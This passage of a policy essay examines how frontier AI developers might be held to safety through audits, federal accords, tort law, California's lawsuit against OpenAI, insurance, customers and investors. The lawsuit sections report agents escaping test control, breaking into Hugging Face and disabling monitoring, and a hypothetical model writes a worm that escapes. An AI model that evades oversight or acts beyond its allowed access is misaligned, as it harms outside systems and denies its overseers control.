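- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

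Both exceptions are reasonable, since testing every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and a small developer may not be able to attract any experts. But the exception for similar models depends on the company's own judgment that its new model is no more dangerous, which an outsider would want to check. The exception for failed searches could apply often while there are so few evaluators. A regulator could reduce abuse by asking what access, payment and publication rights the company had offered evaluators, because a search on poor terms is likely to fail.

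The EU AI Act may be weaker on internal use. Its duties center on models that a company places on the European market, so how they apply to a research model that never leaves the developer is less clear. American state laws explicitly cover catastrophic risk from internal use, though they require little more than a plan and regular summaries.

### Federal promises and proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review describes its four layers:

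1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the possibility that a model gains access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
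4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company addresses the problems they identify.

In the accord, companies promise to fix the problems that auditors find, which Illinois law does not require. The promise has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord includes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not say what an auditor must test or who qualifies as independent. It also does not require companies to publish the reports. If an auditor reported problems with the cyber model and the board committee approved the launch without fixing them, the company would break no law by ignoring the accord, and the public might never learn what the auditor had found.

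The text suggests that turning these steps into law "over time" may make sense. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Its supporters include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who called for a committee vote in September. Congress had not passed any such law by the end of November. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also released a discussion draft of a separate bill, the Great American AI Act.

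The main disagreement about federal law is whether the government should be able to stop a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes a blueprint OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would require CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed evaluation, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

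OpenAI's plan would give the government more information without letting a slow agency hold up a harmless product. But after a clear warning about the cyber model, CAISI could only report it and rely on other laws or public pressure. Under Anthropic's plan, the finding would have direct consequences, but CAISI's mistakes would also do more harm, because a false alarm could block a useful model and a false all-clear could give official approval to a dangerous one.

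Both plans need tests that CAISI does not yet have. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk". She is also concerned about when the blueprint would replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI was ready, companies would temporarily have fewer enforceable duties than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was working.

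Illinois's emergency management agency can let developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state act, but only if that standard requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. The White House Accord is not detailed enough to meet this condition.

### Do mandatory audits become box-ticking?

Some supporters of outside evaluation worry about making it compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then struggle to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. For example, an engineer preparing for a compulsory inspection might answer only the questions asked, without volunteering a worrying result.

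If a law requires an auditor to confirm that a company has a threshold, a testing procedure and a responsible executive, the company can meet all three requirements without finding out whether its model is dangerous. Khan similarly criticizes the audits in OpenAI's blueprint because they would test whether a developer complied with its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

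California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, replies that voluntary testing can also be done just for show, because a company may want to reassure the public without seriously trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A voluntary system also can't cover a developer that refuses to take part, which may be the one that most needs an audit.

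The Gujarat experiment supports part of her argument. Audits there were already compulsory, and they became much more accurate when the researchers changed the auditors' incentives without changing the legal duty. Honest audits were therefore possible under the legal duty, but it was not enough to produce them.

The box-ticking objection is therefore more convincing against audits of paperwork than against mandatory audits in general. An Illinois auditor will be able to catch a company that breaks its promises, hides information without justification or misleads the public. For auditors to catch a company whose tests are too weak, the law would also have to let them repeat a sample of those tests with their own elicitation and judge whether the company's thresholds fit the harms the law is meant to prevent. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues want assessors to examine the incentives inside AI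 companies too, because a sound procedure may fail if managers reward staff for meeting the launch date.

Stricter audits need better standards, but waiting for those standards has drawbacks. Companies have little reason to pay for more auditors until they are required to hire them, and auditors learn which records and tests are useful by doing audits. Illinois's narrower audits can provide that experience from 2028. But if lawmakers treat a clean report on a company's procedures as proof that its models are safe, the audits could make it easier to release a dangerous model.

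## Can lawsuits, insurers, customers and investors make developers act?

California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but a company that harms people may also have to compensate them, which can cost billions. Insurers, customers, lenders and shareholders can lose money on a careless developer too. Any of them could demand safeguards that no regulator requires, but only if they know about the danger and expect to bear some of its cost.

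### When is a developer negligent?

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm depend on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose an auditor reports that the cyber model can break into hardened networks. The developer releases it without stronger safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. To win compensation, the hospital would have to prove four things:

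- Duty: the developer owed the hospital reasonable care. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- Causation: more care would have prevented the harm, and harm of this kind was foreseeable.
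- Damage: the hospital lost money or property, or its patients suffered injuries.

The auditor's report would help the hospital prove breach and causation. A developer can't easily claim that nobody foresaw an attack its own auditor had described in writing. The report would also show which safeguards the auditor recommended, and company emails might show when managers read it. If the developer didn't follow its published framework, it may also have violated California law. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence.

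In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test of reasonable care. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

C < P × H

Here C is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and H is the size of the harm. In the earlier illustration, C is $2 billion and P × H is $4 billion (a 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster), so a reasonable company would wait. H includes the harm to everyone, not just the part the company expects to pay for.

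An audit changes what the developer can say about P. Without one, the developer might argue that it had reasonably estimated the chance of disaster at 0.1%. The expected harm would then be only $0.2 billion, and a delay costing $2 billion would look excessive. Juries rarely have such precise numbers, but they weigh the same considerations informally.

The developer could still defend itself by showing that other experts disagreed with the auditor, that it had added different safeguards, or that the criminals used an ability the audit did not cover. It could also argue that the criminals, not the developer, caused the harm. Courts increasingly accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and developers have publicly warned about cyberattacks for years. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues think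 states could differ just as much over AI. The hospital may also never learn that its attackers used AI, let alone which model.

Victims have an easier case when a model causes harm during the developer's own tests, because no criminal is involved. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a model that, during a capability test, writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. The attack on Hugging Face two years later was similar, although the agents broke in themselves and did far less damage.

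Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Developing frontier models could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add activities to the list.

Negligence law can also add to a developer's commercial reasons for not testing, since a written warning about a danger may later help a victim prove carelessness in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat good records as evidence of care. Strict liability would also reduce the problem, because victims would not have to prove carelessness and so would have less need of the warning.

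### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers activities that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state can use both laws on the public's behalf without waiting for a victim to sue. Bonta did not bring a negligence claim.

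The unfair competition claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is largely about what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, companies could face penalties for breaking voluntary safety promises, even where no AI law makes those promises binding.

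California argues in its nuisance claim that unsafe tests expose companies, public bodies and ordinary people online to more harm than the tests are worth to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is close to Hand's comparison of costs and harms, but the state is asking the court to stop a continuing danger as well as penalize past conduct.

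California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state describes only some of the incidents, including one in June in which OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

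California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops the models. If the court counted 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation, they would owe $5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum, because OpenAI could not rewrite it the way it can rewrite its framework.

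OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also says it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general.

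As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the state's allegations. California has moved quickly so far. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued 18 weeks after the attack. A final judgment could still take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved long before then.

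The case may also affect what other developers disclose. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally could disable monitoring, and a later research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, alleging that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the court penalizes withholding information more heavily than the problems OpenAI disclosed, developers will have a reason to be open.

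At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida accuses the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. These cases could be among the first to show how much weight American courts give to a warning that an AI developer ignored, although they are not about dangerous capabilities.

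### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, proposes offering developers legal protection in exchange for outside supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. A private body would audit each participating developer about once a year, and victims could not sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

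A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw certification from a developer that broke its rules. The government would also check the private bodies. If it revoked a negligent body's license, every developer that body had certified would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to prefer a competent certifier.

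Ball expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would. He thinks developers of general-purpose AI should be protected from lawsuits in much the same way as phone companies, which can't be sued by people who lose money in telephone fraud. This protection would not cover a developer that loses control of its own model. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable, for example, if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people online. OpenAI would therefore have had little protection after the attack on Hugging Face.

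The hospital in the earlier example would be worse off. It could still sue the criminals, but it might never find them, and they might have no money. To win a case against the developer, it would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, which are all harder to prove than ordinary negligence. An audit finding that the developer ignored might be enough if the warning was clear, but warnings are often ambiguous near a capability threshold.

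Protection from lawsuits would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $80 billion to lose waits only because it expects to pay $1.6 billion in compensation on top of $0.6 billion in fines. If criminals would cause the disaster and the developer is immune from the resulting lawsuits, it expects to pay only the fines, and continuing becomes more profitable than waiting. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company whose immunity depends on meeting a standard has less reason to exceed it. This could slow improvement in a field where the best safeguards are still unknown.

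Ball's proposal can partly answer this objection. He suggests that full protection might apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection entirely. The latter would restore the threat of liability for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. California and Connecticut have chosen weaker protections, under which an audit or certification can help a company in court without making it immune.

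### How insurance could reward safeguards

A developer that faces lawsuits may want insurance against them, which gives insurers a reason to care about its safeguards. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains that insurers can refuse to cover companies that do not meet a safety standard, charge less to companies with better safeguards, and inspect or monitor their customers. They can also exclude certain losses from a policy and refuse a claim if the customer acted recklessly. A developer that ignored an audit finding could therefore lose a lawsuit and have its insurance claim refused.

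Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy pays up to $5 billion. Without a certain safeguard, the insurer expects to pay the full amount in 2% of years, an average of $100 million a year. With the safeguard, it expects to pay the full amount in 0.5% of years, an average of $25 million a year. If the premium falls by the difference, the developer will install the safeguard as long as it costs less than $75 million a year.

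That saving is far too small to justify a $2 billion delay. A lower premium would offset that cost only if the delay removed a 2% chance of a $100 billion claim. Insurance is therefore better suited to rewarding monitoring, security and access controls than to persuading a company to hold back its most valuable model.

An insurer can take account of harm that its customers ignore. A fire-resistant house, for example, also protects the houses next to it, but its owner has little financial reason to pay for the neighbors' safety. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. According to Trout, fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia encouraged brick construction and improved firefighting equipment. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly pay for safety research that each of them would prefer to leave to the others.

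Nuclear power is a closer comparison because serious accidents are rare and extremely expensive. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments require operators of US civilian reactors to carry insurance. Insurers inspect the plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and credits insurers with part of the decline. Nuclear plants also have a government regulator that can shut them down, so the record does not show what insurers could achieve alone.

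Nuclear insurers also estimated the risk surprisingly well with very little data. In the 1970s, they expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate would mean a serious incident every 4 years, and the government's would mean one every 200.

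### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to resemble cyber insurance, which they think has done little to make customers more secure. Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. Attackers also changed their methods, which made past losses a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware and had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

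Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed technical details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Closer inspection might have driven customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. In the illustration above, if half the customers have the safeguard and the insurer can't tell which ones, it might charge everyone $62.5 million. A developer that pays for the safeguard then saves nothing on its premium.

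Even after an incident, insurers did not always learn which safeguards had failed. The lawyers they provide to oversee investigations sometimes don't want that information recorded, because victims could use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers will protect AI companies from lawsuits in similar ways without making their models safer. An audit that a company has to publish would be harder to hide than an internal investigation, which is one advantage of Illinois's law.

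Trout, who did this research before he joined an AI underwriting company, replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as two-step login. He also argues that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was at first, because insurers can hire experts to attack a live model at little cost. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size and activity would rise as the developer deployed its models more widely, discouraging some risky growth.

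His point about cheap testing is only partly convincing. An insurer can find many weaknesses in a chatbot cheaply, but to rule out a dangerous capability it would need the same expensive elicitation as any other evaluator. Cyber insurers also took about two decades to make these improvements, while the best AI models change within months.

The structure of the insurance market may matter as much as the technology. Cyber insurers compete for many customers, who can avoid a demanding inspection by choosing another company. Nuclear insurers cover a small number of plants through shared pools, so an operator has few alternatives. Insurers of frontier AI would also have few potential customers, but the risks change as quickly as those in cybersecurity. A shared pool with strong inspection rights could stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer, but it would not by itself make the risk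 easier to measure.

### Disasters too large to insure

Insurers can usually pay claims because their customers do not all have accidents at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, and $200 million would cover its losses in more than 99% of years. But if all 1,000 customers depend on the same AI model and their claims would all come from the same flaw, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve to cover that loss.

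Insurers often respond to such risks by leaving the market. After paying for $32.5 billion in losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001, they reduced or stopped selling terrorism coverage, and the US government had to step in. The $200 billion disaster in the earlier illustration would cost about six times as much.

By 2026, insurers were treating AI cautiously. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced forms for excluding AI losses that January, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Through its cloud business, Google has arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer policies that explicitly cover AI, but such arrangements remain the exception. Several start-ups also help insurers price AI risk or provide dedicated coverage.

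Most of this activity concerns businesses that use AI, not catastrophes that a frontier developer might cause. Trout reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough coverage even for lawsuits over much smaller harms. He expects the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A subsidiary can set money aside, but it is not independent enough to restrain its parent.

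Better data might bring more insurers into the market. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would make AI insurance possible by creating a profession of independent verifiers. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to collect reports on incidents and safeguards before relying on insurers. The two ideas are compatible, since an insurer needs to know both how often accidents happen and whether a particular customer is careful.

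### Could the insurer choose the auditor?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers under the current proposals. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. The insurer would decide who checks the developer for mistakes, and would have its own capital at risk if they missed one.

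Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to carry $20 billion of coverage. Before selling a policy, an insurer hires an auditor to assess the cyber model. If the auditor finds that the model can attack hardened networks, the insurer can demand safeguards, raise the premium or refuse to cover the release. The developer can't dismiss the auditor, and it can't lawfully launch the model without coverage. The insurer has no reason to want a falsely reassuring report, because it would have to pay if the model caused a disaster.

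Several things weaken insurers' incentive to prevent harm. A developer could choose the insurer whose auditors are least thorough. That insurer would risk a large loss, but if the loss is likely only once in 50 years, its managers could collect bonuses for decades before finding out that they had charged too little. An insurer that could lose at most $20 billion would have little reason to treat a $200 billion disaster as worse than a $20 billion one, though the public would. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to the model, because no victim will win a claim.

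Trout proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could remove some of the competition between insurers. Each member would pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others to be careful. Insurance law also exempts such arrangements from much of federal antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor. Trout suggests that if the developers refused, the government could require coverage and have insurers provide it jointly, as they do for some nuclear risks.

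Developers may not trust a mutual that inspects their unreleased models on behalf of their rivals. The mutual would need independent inspectors and strict limits on what those inspectors could tell other members. A few developers also can't pool enough money for the largest disasters. If five members each contributed $10 billion, they could cover only a quarter of a $200 billion loss, and the government would probably have to cover some of the rest. For losses that members can cover, compulsory insurance is still a reasonable way to improve audits, because it changes who chooses the auditor.

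### What customers can demand

A large customer can refuse to buy an AI model unless an independent auditor has checked it. Customers already do this for some kinds of risk. US federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security assessment under the FedRAMP program, and many companies ask software suppliers for an independent report on their security controls. These checks mostly concern the protection of customers' data and do not establish whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

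A contract could extend the same approach to dangerous capabilities. For example, it could require an audit of each new model, give the customer a summary of the findings, and let the customer cancel if the developer ignored a serious one. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, raised the possibility that big companies buying AI would demand audits to make sure that models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. His organization promotes such audits, and its funders include an AI underwriting company.

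One customer rarely has enough influence to force a delay. A contract worth $200 million a year provides only 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $40 billion. The customer may also be reluctant to leave if the developer has the best model. A government has more influence if all its agencies use the same contract terms, especially if other large customers adopt them too.

Buyers are also likely to ask for protections that serve them rather than the public. A bank wants to know that a model will not leak its data or make costly errors, but it loses nothing if another customer uses the model to attack a hospital. Suppose a safeguard costs each of 1,000 customers $100,000 a year, or $100 million in total, and removes a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $200 million a year to society. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall on those customers,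 it is worth just $20,000 a year to each of them, and none has a good commercial reason to pay for it.

Some safeguards make the product worse for honest customers. For instance, the monitoring on GPT-6 Astra can interrupt legitimate work. A buyer comparing two models might prefer the one with fewer restrictions, even if it is easier to misuse. Governments are a partial exception because they must deal with the consequences of an attack on their citizens. But a public agency whose contract addresses only its own data and budget will still overlook the risk of such an attack.

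### Lenders, shareholders and stock listings

Lenders can attach conditions to a loan. Banks often require large construction projects to carry terrorism insurance, for example, and when that insurance became scarce after the September 11 attacks, major projects stalled, according to Trout. A bank that finances data centers could similarly require a developer to obtain an audit or liability insurance before releasing each part of a loan. This would give a developer that needs the money a strong incentive to comply, but would have little effect on one with plenty of cash.

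Shareholders can elect directors and vote on proposals at annual meetings, and they could use these powers to demand independent audits or to link executives' pay to safety. But some founders keep most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Private investors can ask for a board seat or an audit when they negotiate an investment, but investors compete to fund the leading developers, so those developers can easily find someone who asks for less.

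Pension funds and other investors with shares in thousands of companies have a better reason to care about harm to outsiders than an investor whose wealth is mostly in one AI company. If an AI model disabled a country's power grid, they would lose money on their other investments as well. The investor with most of their wealth in the AI company might accept that danger in return for faster growth.

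A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a registration statement. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in that statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to ask whether an auditor has found something the company has not disclosed. These disclosure duties now apply to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November.

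General warnings about risk may not protect a developer from lawsuits by its investors. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had misled them by describing security failures as a possible risk after it had already discovered one. A developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that a future model might become dangerous when an auditor had already found that its current model was dangerous.

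Disclosure duties, however, protect investors' money and do not require a company to fix the danger. A developer could report the finding accurately and launch the model anyway. Investors might even welcome the news, because a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software is also a valuable product. They will press for a delay only if they expect lawsuits, regulation or lost customers to cost more than the launch earns.

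### Which pressure works in time?

Suppose an auditor warns a developer about the cyber model two weeks before launch. The table compares what each group could do.

| Pressure | Speed | Strength | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Usually after the harm, with a judgment years later; the threat may work earlier | Potentially all of the company's assets, or a court order to change its practices | Harm that victims cannot trace to a model; damage beyond the company's assets |
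| Insurers | Before the harm, when a policy starts or comes up for renewal | Usually a modest change in premium; much stronger if the company cannot operate without coverage | Excluded losses; damage above the policy limit; companies that insure themselves |
| Customers | Immediately for new sales; later if a contract has no exit clause | Depends on their share of revenue and whether they have a good alternative | Most harm to outsiders; models that the developer uses only internally |
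| Investors | When a company needs new money; slowly through shareholder votes | Strong for a company short of cash; weak against a founder with control | Dangers that do not threaten their returns |

Only customers, or an insurer or lender whose contract covers new models, could realistically affect a launch two weeks away. They would have to know about the audit's finding, and today that depends mostly on the developer. If a contract required the auditor to notify them directly, they would find out sooner than by waiting for a published report, but the developer would have to agree to this in advance.

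Most of the other pressure on developers comes indirectly from liability. Insurers inspect developers because courts can make developers pay damages, and investors worry about a dangerous launch partly for the same reason. If a law made certified developers immune from lawsuits over misuse, their insurers would have no misuse claims to pay, and so no financial reason to check the safeguards against misuse.
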